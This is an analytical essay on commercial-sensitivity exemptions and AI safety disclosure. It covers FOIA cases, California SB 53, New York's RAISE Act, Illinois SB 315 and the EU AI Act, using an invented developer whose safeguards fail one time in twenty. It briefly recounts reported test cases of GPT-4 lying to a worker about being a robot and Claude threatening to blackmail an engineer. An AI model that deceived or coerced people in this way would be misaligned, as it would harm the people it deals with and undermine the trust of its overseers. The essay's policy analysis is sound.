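# Commercial-sensitivity exemptions and the withholding of AI safety findings

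## What the exemptions are and what counts as a safety finding

Laws that make companies publish information usually include a commercial-sensitivity exemption, which lets companies leave out information that would hurt their business if published. Company reporting law, chemical and medicines regulation and freedom-of-information statutes all contain such exemptions, and since 2025 so do laws on artificial intelligence. The AI laws deal with a new kind of information, the safety finding, which is what a test, assessment or incident showed about a model's capacity to cause harm or about how well its safeguards work. The dispute is over whether a company may ever treat a safety finding as commercially sensitive.

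An imaginary developer is about to release a large model in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model. This developer's testers switched the safeguards off and found that the model gave people with no biology training real help in planning to make a pathogen. With the safeguards back on, the model refused nearly all such requests, but the testers still got past the safeguards in about one attempt in twenty. A hospital group is close to signing a large contract with the developer, but will probably buy from a competitor if it learns of that failure rate. The developer wants to publish the summary with that result redacted as a trade secret.

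The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Why disclosure laws contain commercial exemptions

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which has produced decades of argument on this point, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information supplied by a business. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition Exemption 4* (2004) gives two reasons for the exemption. The government needs reliable information from businesses, and a business that has to hand information over should not suffer a competitive disadvantage for doing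 so.

The worry about disadvantage rests on the concern that competitors will free-ride on a company's research. This concern came up in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Admin* (1983), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Makers of lens implants for cataract patients had given the Food and Drug Administration thousands of reports of adverse reactions, and the agency refused a consumer group's request for them. The trial court largely backed the agency, reasoning that disclosure would give competitors the benefit of costly research and testing for free. The appeals court thought the trial judge had defined "trade secrets" too broadly, but it agreed that most of the documents contained confidential commercial information. American courts have therefore let an agency withhold data on patients' complications for commercial reasons, so safety data does not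 obviously fall outside such exemptions.

The need to keep information flowing to government applies poorly to AI, because under a publication statute the developer posts the document on its own website and no agency has to persuade the developer to share it. The concern about free-riding applies better, since a developer may spend months building a good test for biological misuse that a competitor who reads the full method can run the following week. But that is a reason to protect the test, and the developer in the example wants to withhold the result.

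### What a safety report contains

Developers usually publish their results in what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and others call system cards, which describe a new system's properties and risks. The cards contain several kinds of information, and the case for secrecy differs from one kind to another.

| Kind of information | In the imaginary report | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety finding | Real help to novices with safeguards off; one attempt in twenty succeeds with them on | Customers, investors and regulators may act on it; competitors can rarely copy it |
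| Test method | The tasks, the choice of testers, the scoring | Competitors, who save the cost of designing a test |
| Elicitation techniques | The prompts, tools and extra training that drew out the model's full ability | Competitors and attackers |
| Safeguard design | How the filters work and when they trigger | Competitors and attackers |
| Training details | Data, computing power, training recipe | Mostly competitors |
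| Raw outputs | The model's actual answers about pathogens | Attackers |

The rows cannot always be separated. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, imagines an inexpensive new testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its premise alone. The developer might then redact the whole procedure and still comply with the law. Readers would have the finding but no way to judge it, because one success in twenty means something different after an afternoon of testing by amateurs than after a month of testing by specialists. Hattingh also points out that the existence of a capability can itself be a trade secret. If nobody else thought a model could have that capability, competitors would learn from the disclosure that it is worth pursuing.

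An exemption that controls only redactions does not address test results a company chose to leave out of its report, and readers see no redaction to show that those results are missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, would have developers state whether they ran unreported evaluations on earlier versions of the model and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication.

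Safety findings are either pre-mitigation, describing a model before its safeguards are in place, or post-mitigation, describing it afterwards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses no requests. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so this version may not exist, and they then have to build a "helpful-only" model for the test. The post-mitigation model has had safety training or has input and output filters, and is normally the version customers use.

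Pre-mitigation tests estimate what someone could do after fully bypassing the safeguards, whether by tricking the model, retraining it through a service the developer sells, or stealing it. Post-mitigation tests estimate what someone could do with the product as sold. Both can underestimate the potential harm, because testers may not draw out everything the model can do and people keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

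The pre- and post-mitigation results have to be read together. If a report gives only the post-mitigation result, a model with a high refusal rate looks safe, though it may have a dangerous capability behind safeguards that somebody will eventually break. A model with a low refusal rate looks alarming, but if it has no dangerous capability to begin with, Bowen and colleagues think it may still be safe to release, with stronger safeguards needed before its more capable successors. A company that may redact one result can therefore change what the other appears to mean without writing anything false. Bowen and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of both results to approved government bodies. Public reports could leave some information out, but should at a minimum say whether the model crossed set thresholds.

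### What makes something a trade secret

To be a trade secret, information must have economic value because competitors do not know it, and the company must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, such as access controls and confidentiality agreements. Hattingh stresses that many kinds of information can qualify, including model architecture, training data, business strategy, research ideas, and even knowledge of what does not work.

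The one-in-twenty result easily meets the secrecy requirement, but the value requirement is harder to meet. Keeping the number quiet is certainly worth money to the developer, but only because the hospital group doesn't know it, and a competitor who learned the number could do little with it except quote it to the hospital group. The result therefore seems to fit the value requirement poorly, though it might still qualify, because a result showing that a particular type of filter fails could save a competitor the trouble of building that filter. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody litigates the question, and Hattingh worries that until then a company has every incentive to redact whatever arguably qualifies.

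Some American law defines trade secrets much more narrowly. For FOIA purposes, the D.C. Circuit limits them to plans, formulas, processes and devices used in making a product, according to the Department of Justice's later guide to Exemption 4. In 2001 the same court held that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets, because they concern the end product and reveal nothing about how it is made. A safety finding describes how a model performs, so most findings would not be trade secrets under this definition. But FOIA also protects confidential commercial information that is not a trade secret, which is how the lens makers kept most of their data private.

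Company reporting law uses a different standard, the serious-prejudice test, under which a company may omit a required item only if disclosure would seriously prejudice its commercial position. The test depends on how much harm publication would do, and the information need not be a trade secret. Securities law uses the standard of materiality, and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Here commercial damage is a reason to disclose, since investors would want to know about a result that would drive away large customers.

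### Copying harm and reaction harm

"Commercial harm" covers two kinds of harm. Copying harm occurs when a competitor uses what it learns from the document to improve its own product. Reaction harm occurs when customers, investors or regulators act on bad news in the document. Whether a company may withhold a safety finding often depends on which kind the exemption protects against.

In *United Technologies Corporation v. United States Department of Defense* (D.C. Cir. 2010), two companies claimed that releasing records of their quality problems would harm them competitively in two ways. Reporters in Connecticut had asked for government records on Sikorsky, which makes the Black Hawk helicopter, and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. The Defense Department decided to release the records with some passages removed, and the companies sued. They predicted that competitors would use the records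 against them with foreign customers, who they said would overreact because they did not know how exacting American inspectors are. They also predicted that competitors would study the records to improve their own manufacturing and quality control.

The court rejected the companies' concern about customers. Exemption 4 protected against competitors making "affirmative use" of proprietary information, and drawing a customer's attention to an unfavourable evaluation did not count as such use. The companies had more success with their concern about manufacturing. Even with the redactions, the records identified particular parts and described the timing and criteria of internal inspections. The department had not explained why competitors could not use these details, so the court sent the case back for it to do so.

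So a competitor's involvement does not turn reaction harm into copying harm, even if a rival AI company puts the one-in-twenty figure in its sales pitch. The case also shows that one document can threaten both kinds of harm. Much then depends on whether someone can remove the method and leave the finding intelligible. Sikorsky said its process information was "inextricably intertwined" with the quality findings, and AI developers will presumably say the same.

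A court reached the same conclusion about embarrassment in an earlier dispute over a General Electric report held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to ELR's summary, *General Elec. Co. v. NRC*, the court did not read the law on commercial secrets as barring the release of a report that was "merely embarrassing".

The 2010 ruling needs a large qualification under current FOIA law, though. In 2019 the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that "confidential" means private or secret, and rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm that the D.C. Circuit had relied on. According to the National Law Review, a contractor that customarily keeps its information private, and supplied it under an assurance of privacy, should no longer have to prove such harm. The contractor can therefore more easily keep a bad result secret without identifying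 anything a competitor could copy.

The distinction still appears in the cases. Bloomberg Law's *Shielding Lethal Injection Contractors’ Identities Not Justified* reports that in 2023, in a case about companies that supplied drugs for executions, the D.C. Circuit said Exemption 4 does not cover everything whose disclosure could do commercial damage. The suppliers still won on remand in 2024, when the trial court found that their names were commercial information, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar. 31, 2024* (2024). In August 2026 a district court upheld the withholding of documents submitted by the meat company Tyson Foods but still found foreseeable competitive harm, according to an unofficial summary, LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026).

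These rulings concern records that agencies hold, so they don't decide what an AI statute means. They do show that the wording of an exemption matters a great deal. If it covers only harm from copying, the imaginary developer publishes its one-in-twenty result and withholds the design of its filters. Under an exemption for any serious commercial harm, the developer has a stronger case for withholding the result the worse it is.

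### Security and public-safety grounds

Developers also have to consider attackers. California's redaction clause lists cybersecurity, public safety and national security separately from trade secrets, and one passage can fall under several of these headings. For example, a competitor would want the prompts that defeated the filters because they cost money to find, and an attacker could use them as instructions.

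It is easy to confuse security grounds for withholding a finding with commercial ones. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper about system cards, warns in a single sentence that disclosure may give attackers a roadmap and may create legal and reputational liabilities for the company. Its proposed remedy deals only with the attackers. Companies would publish their evaluation methods and the high-level hazards, but would share red-team prompts (the attacks that testers tried), filter thresholds and bypass recipes only through trusted channels. Under that arrangement, a company would still publish a headline result that embarrassed it.

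Security and trade secrets also need different treatment as grounds for withholding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, says developers can publish general details of a model's risks without harming security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks, while details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it. That secrecy can end once the vulnerability is fixed. On trade secrets, the report argues that publishing what competitors already know does a company little or no harm, and that sensitive commercial information can go to the government if the government stores it securely.

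*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades what a developer might show outside evaluators about its safeguards, from a plain list of safety mechanisms, through figures on how well the filters classify requests, up to the filter thresholds and the classifier's own weights. Each step gives evaluators more to check but also gives attackers more to use. The one-in-twenty failure rate falls around the middle of this scale, so the security objection to publishing it has some merit. But an attacker would learn little from a single overall rate except that repeated attempts might work, and would learn much more from a breakdown by topic and method of attack.

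Because the grounds are separate, defeating a commercial claim does not guarantee publication. Under Hattingh's proposed rule, developers could not use trade secrecy to redact what the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, but they could still withhold the same passage to protect public safety.

### Three positions

The permissive view is that a company may withhold a test result, like any other valuable business information, if publishing it would do the company enough harm. The exclusionary view is that commercial harm never justifies withholding a safety finding, although a security risk sometimes does. Hattingh defends the outside-review view, which is that a company may claim commercial secrecy for a finding, but somebody outside the company must be able to check the claim and overrule it when the public's need to know is strong enough.

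## What AI laws require developers to publish and let them redact

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois later copied most of its publication rules, including the redaction clause. Under the European Union's rules, the regulator instead receives the full safety report, and the public may receive very little.

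### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* places its publication duties mainly on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its response to safety incidents.

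The company must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

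Many safety findings fall outside these duties. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The imaginary developer's finding about pathogens qualifies, but a finding that a model encourages individual users to harm themselves would not. The summaries also cover only assessments that the company conducts under a framework it writes itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill for a September hearing, that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess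 and manage these risks.

### California's redaction clause

Subdivision (f) of the section lets a developer make redactions "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

The word "necessary" mostly limits how much a developer may redact. It is a weaker limit than it looks, because publishing a trade secret destroys it, so some redaction will always be necessary if a result really is a trade secret. But if deleting the name of a filter would protect the secret, the developer shouldn't black out the whole paragraph on how often the filter failed.

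What a developer may redact also depends on what counts as a trade secret, which SB 53 does not define. A court would probably borrow the definition in California's general trade-secrets statute, which covers information that has value because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it. The imaginary developer could rely on the words "to the public", which arguably include the hospital group. But it would still have to show that the value comes from the information itself and not just from the customer's ignorance of a defect.

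The list of permitted grounds for redaction also weakens the developer's case. It includes trade secrets but not other confidential commercial information, the category that let the lens makers keep their data private under FOIA. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's author described developers as publishing redacted frameworks "to protect intellectual property". That purpose fits harm from copying much better than the loss of a hospital contract. On the better reading, the developer can't redact the failure rate merely because customers would react badly. But the developer initially decides what to redact, and nobody checks that decision before publication.

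A developer that redacts something must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document and keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer must give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception makes sense because an explanation can reveal the secret, but the most sensitive redactions may therefore come with the least explanation. If the developer claims that the existence of a capability is itself a trade secret, readers may learn only that something is missing.

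SB 53 has no public-interest override, so a developer may withhold a genuine trade secret no matter how much the public needs it. Developers don't routinely file the unredacted text with anyone, and the statute gives readers and state officials no procedure for contesting a redaction. Hattingh criticizes the clause largely because of these gaps. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have filled one of them by letting the attorney general request unredacted copies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

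According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the attorney general can still sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a "compliant document". A report with an unnecessary redaction is presumably not compliant. The attorney general would first have to suspect a problem and then use general investigative powers to obtain the missing text, which the developer must keep for five years.

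SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A tester who knew the company had redacted a result without good reason could therefore report it. Outside contractors have no such protection, because legislators removed them from the bill.

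Developers could also use federal contracts to withhold findings. The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a federal agency tested the model under a contract that forbade publication, the developer could argue that it need not publish the results at all.

### Leaving a result out of a summary

A developer may be able to withhold a result without using the redaction clause, because the statute requires only summaries. Suppose testers got past a developer's safeguards in about one attempt in twenty. The developer could publish that number, or it could redact it, in which case it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the number for five years. It could also write that "testing found the safeguards effective against the great majority of attempts". That sentence redacts nothing, so the developer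 does not have to explain the omission, and subdivision (f) does not require it to keep the number.

The hospital group would learn much more from the blacked-out version than from the smooth summary. It would at least know that a number existed and could ask for it during the contract negotiations, which the summary gives it no reason to do.

The report has to summarise the results as well as the assessments, so a list of the tests performed would not be enough. According to the committee's analysis, the required contents include evaluations of how effective the mitigations are, which would cover the one-in-twenty result. But the enacted text refers only to the results of catastrophic-risk assessments, so a developer could try to argue that a test of its filters was not one.

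The other limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban applies wherever the statement is made, including in a sales presentation or a transparency report. The developer could not say that its testers had found no way past the safeguards. Publishing the high refusal rate without mentioning that testers had often got past the safeguards would also carry a serious risk of breaking the ban, because a true statement can mislead by omission.

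"Effective against the great majority of attempts" is harder to challenge. Blocking 95 per cent of attempts fits that description, so a court would have to decide whether a reader would take the phrase to mean something better. The difference between 95 and 99.99 per cent matters greatly for a biological weapon, because an attacker can keep trying. The developer could reply that a summary has to use general words. And if the summary omits a particular result, there may be no statement about it to which the ban could apply.

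The ban also exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so an honest but careless claim is not protected. But the exception helps a company whose staff thought a vague summary was fair, especially while there is no settled practice on how much detail a summary needs. The committee lists the exception among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents.

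### What California moved out of public view

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. The final version instead requires large developers to send a summary of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are reports of critical safety incidents.

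According to the committee's own analysis, the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, while transparency reports describe only released models. A company could use a powerful unreleased model to write code or do research for months, and the public would see no assessment of it unless the company volunteered one.

The legislature justified this secrecy by formally finding that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not cite commercial harm as the reason. However, the annual, anonymised incident reports that the office must publish from 2027 may not include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

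The filing at least gives a public body some safety findings. The redaction clause applies only to documents that a developer publishes, so it doesn't let the developer redact the confidential summary. But the office receives a summary rather than the underlying results, and it faces the same problem as the hospital group if the developer has left something out.

Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030. An auditor who could compare the full test results with the published summary would have had a good chance of noticing omissions that were not marked as redactions.

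### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was considerably stronger in its original version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, that version required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also required annual independent audits.

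Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's and removed both the audits and the access to unredacted protocols.

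The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its redaction clause matches California's: developers may redact on the same grounds and only where necessary, must describe and justify their redactions, and must keep the unredacted material for five years. Like California's law, it also requires summaries of results and bans misleading statements, with the same good-faith exception. The imaginary developer would therefore have the same options in both states.

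New York differs in having a regulator that can add to the rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider further "reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. The statute's examples include disclosing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office.

The extent of this power is uncertain. The office could plausibly require developers to file unredacted transparency reports in confidence, because the redaction clause covers only documents that developers publish under the Act's transparency section. A rule ordering developers to publish trade secrets would be much easier to challenge, because the legislature expressly allowed developers to redact them. As a middle course, the office might specify what a summary must contain, such as both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results,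 which would address omissions without changing the redaction clause.

California has no office with comparable power. Its Office of Emergency Services can make rules recognising equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, but SB 53 gives it no authority to say what a summary must include or when a redaction is necessary.

New York's RAISE Act also has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it doesn't give testers the specific protection they would have in California when reporting an unjustified redaction.

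### Illinois

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in 2026. Its redaction clause follows California's almost word for word. Developers must publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make results easier to compare across companies but does not address missing results.

From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published. It may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, take no notes and sign a confidentiality agreement.

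The audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor could conclude that a redaction was unnecessary, or that a summary left out results it should have included, and report this as a material deviation. Neither California nor New York gives an outsider this role. However, the auditor cannot order publication. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

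State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted copy. They may request access to the report, but under the Act this access is also subject to redactions. A developer could therefore redact a passage in which the auditor criticises one of its other redactions. However, the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them.

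The Illinois audit provisions allow security measures to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", but the redaction clause lists trade secrets and not confidential business information. Courts often assume that legislators intend such differences. If this one was intentional, a developer cannot redact a finding under the Illinois clause merely because it is confidential and commercially awkward. That would support the narrower reading of the identical redaction clauses in California and New York.

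### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Article 55 requires the companies that provide these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. It does not require them to publish their safety findings. The main thing the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish is a summary of the training data.

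A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail on how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't have to show compliance by other means. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a framework and then a Model Report for each model. The report covers the company's risk assessment, evaluation results, safeguards and reasons for thinking the model is safe enough to release. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so a company cannot cite commercial sensitivity to withhold any of the report's results from the regulator. The imaginary developer would have to give the AI Office its one-in-twenty result, along with enough detail about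 the testing to interpret that result.

The public has a much weaker right to this information. Signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and Model Report only if, and as far as, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A published summary must include a high-level description of the results and safeguards, but signatories may remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to avoid weakening the safeguards.

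"Sensitive commercial information" is a broader phrase than "trade secrets", and its ordinary meaning covers reaction harm such as the loss of the hospital contract. Unlike American law, the Code does not require developers to describe and justify each redaction. A European reader may therefore be unable to tell that a result is missing, although the AI Office has it.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, including its AI Office, and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that they obtain in their work. It makes an exception where EU trade-secrets law permits disclosure, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, but this exception mainly protects people who disclose secrets and does not create a procedure for publishing Model Reports.

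A separate EU law gives the public a right to request documents held by EU institutions, and someone could use it to request a Model Report. Institutions may refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It is unclear how that override fits with Article 78. The Commission would also have strong reasons to resist such a request, because companies may write less candid reports if they expect them to become public.

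### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of results | Summary with each new model | Summary with each new model | Machine-readable summary with each new model | High-level description, where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Commercial ground for removal | Trade secrets | Trade secrets | Trade secrets | Sensitive commercial information |
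| Duty to explain removals | Yes, as far as the secret allows | Yes, as far as the secret allows | Yes, as far as the secret allows | No |
| Outsider who sees the full text | None routinely | None routinely, but the new office may add filing duties | Independent auditor | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
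| Timing | In force since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Enforcement and federal preemption

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A hospital group that signed a contract relying on a vague summary could not sue the developer under the AI statute, though it might have a claim under contract or fraud law. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had wanted maximums of $10 million and $30 million. If an honest report would lose a developer a contract worth hundreds of millions, a $1 million fine is not much of a deterrent, although the bad publicity from a lawsuit might be.

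The state laws may not survive in their present form. Shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress could override these laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the New York law in April as in tension with the administration's push for a single federal statute. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation. The state laws also face constitutional objections, and xAI has already sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish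 information about their training data.

Some state laws also allow federal standards to replace some of their duties. California and New York let a developer follow a recognised federal standard instead of their incident-reporting rules, but the publication duties still apply. Illinois goes further by treating a developer that follows a designated federal standard as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets that standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal standard must match the state's requirements on incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits. Those requirements do not include publishing test results, so a federal regime with confidential reports and good audits might qualify, and a developer could then argue that it no longer had to publish its findings in Illinois.

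## The case for letting commercial secrecy cover test results

The trade associations that opposed SB 53 said that publication would expose trade secrets and help attackers. There are also economic arguments for secrecy, about who pays for testing, how readers treat companies that publish, and whether companies will keep testing if they have to publish what they find.

### What the industry asked for

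In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the redaction clause. They argued that it would be better never to require developers to disclose trade secrets or other "confidential or proprietary information" than to make them justify redactions. This change would let a developer leave out a sensitive result without marking a redaction, and "proprietary" covers much more than trade secrets.

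The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, partly because of "competitive risks associated with the timing and scope of transparency reports". It didn't specify the risks, but developers must publish by release day, when competitors are most curious about the model. The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter on behalf of members including OpenAI and Microsoft, warns that publishing detailed risk assessments and safeguards could give bad actors a roadmap. The letter also opposes independent audits, partly because auditors would need to see confidential information.

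Legislators made some concessions. According to the committee's earlier analysis, amendments that the bill's author accepted in July would have required developers to publish the results of any threshold tests, the results of their mitigations and the reasoning behind their conclusions. The final Act requires summaries instead, a change the three associations welcomed.

### Results that reveal capabilities, plans or methods

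Suppose a developer reports that its new model can run a robotic chemistry laboratory for a week without help. Competitors learn that this is possible, that the developer is working on it, and roughly how far it has got. The choice of test can be revealing even if the model fails, because a company wouldn't build such a test unless it expected its models to control laboratories soon.

This argument is strongest before release, and California already keeps summaries about internally used models confidential. Once a model is on sale, a competitor can buy access and test it, so the secret may last only weeks. For a released model, the argument supports removing the details of how testers drew out the capability, and perhaps a short delay in reporting a capability that nobody expected. It helps the imaginary developer very little, because a competitor who learns that one attempt in twenty gets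 past the developer's filters still doesn't know how the filters work.

The industry's point about attackers has a long history in computer security, which Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) compare with AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder. But the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack a researcher found, so someone else may find the flaw whether or not the company publishes. Security researchers therefore usually tell the company first, and tell the public once the company has had time to fix the flaw.

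That practice, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends, assumes that a repair is possible. If nobody knows how to stop a whole class of attacks on language models, the successful prompts might have to stay secret indefinitely, but that is no reason to withhold the failure rate.

### Competitors who free-ride on testing

If competitors can copy a published test for free, every company has less reason to pay to develop the next one. This harm comes from copying, so it justifies protecting the test method.

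Competitors can sometimes free-ride on a developer's published test results. Leading models resemble one another, so a report that one of them helps novices plan a pathogen suggests that others of similar size do as well. A competitor could rely on that report instead of running its own test, or drop plans for a type of filter that the report shows to be weak.

The argument that secrecy protects a company's investment in testing does apply to some findings, but it is an odd reason to withhold them. The public is better off if every developer learns that a type of filter fails than if each has to discover it separately. If the worry is that the first company pays for all the testing, legislators could require the others to run comparable tests or share the expense. Secrecy would protect the first company's investment by leaving its competitors' customers exposed to a danger it had already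 found.

### Punishing the company that tests most

The imaginary developer tested its safeguards thoroughly and found that they failed one time in twenty. A competitor that spent an afternoon testing its own might report no failures. The hospital group compares the two reports and buys from the competitor, whose product may well be worse.

To show that models can behave dangerously, the committee's September analysis describes GPT-4 lying to a human worker about being a robot and Claude threatening to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported these findings in their system cards. A company that had never run such tests would have given legislators no such examples. The committee notes that system cards vary widely in detail, which can make some models falsely appear safer than others.

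The harm here comes from how people react to the findings, so the argument does concern the findings themselves. But an exemption wouldn't solve the problem. If one developer publishes its failure rate and another withholds it as commercially sensitive, the candid developer looks even worse. Readers need results they can compare, with enough detail about the testing to show how thoroughly each company tested.

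Anthropic started from the same incentives and argued the opposite. In its letter supporting SB 53, it warned that without the bill, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and said a common duty would put them on equal terms. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it already published long system cards and the duty would burden it less than others. The expert group that Newsom convened similarly predicted a "race to the top" if companies disclosed their risk assessments and outsiders verified them. SB 53 requires disclosure but not verification, and it lets each developer choose its own tests. The complaint about selective readers is therefore still a fair criticism of the Act, though not a good argument for more secrecy.

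### Why readers distrust silence

A defender of secrecy might say that the law needn't force companies to publish test results, because customers will draw their own conclusions when a company withholds them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed this idea in 1981.

In a simple model, each company has a safety result between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely and higher values safer. Buyers pay a price equal to the result they expect. If every company stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50. Every company above 50 would then publish to get a higher price. The silent companies would now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the only silent companies are those with a result of 0, which have nothing to gain by publishing.

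The argument holds only if buyers know the company has a result, believe what it publishes and draw sensible conclusions from what it withholds. Publishing must also cost the company nothing. Robert Verrecchia dropped this last assumption in a 1983 paper, in which a manager decides whether to release information that will affect the company's share price.

Suppose that publishing costs a company 20, because competitors learn something useful from the document, and that the cost is the same whether the result is good or bad. Let t be the lowest result that any company publishes. The silent companies are then spread evenly between 0 and t, and buyers value them at the average, t/2. A company that publishes a result v keeps v − 20, so it publishes when

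v − 20 ≥ t/2.

A company exactly at the threshold has v = t and doesn't mind either way:

t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40.

Companies withhold every result below 40. A company with a result of 50 keeps 30 if it publishes and gets 20 if it stays silent, so it publishes. A company with a result of 30 would keep only 10 if it published, so it stays silent and gets 20.

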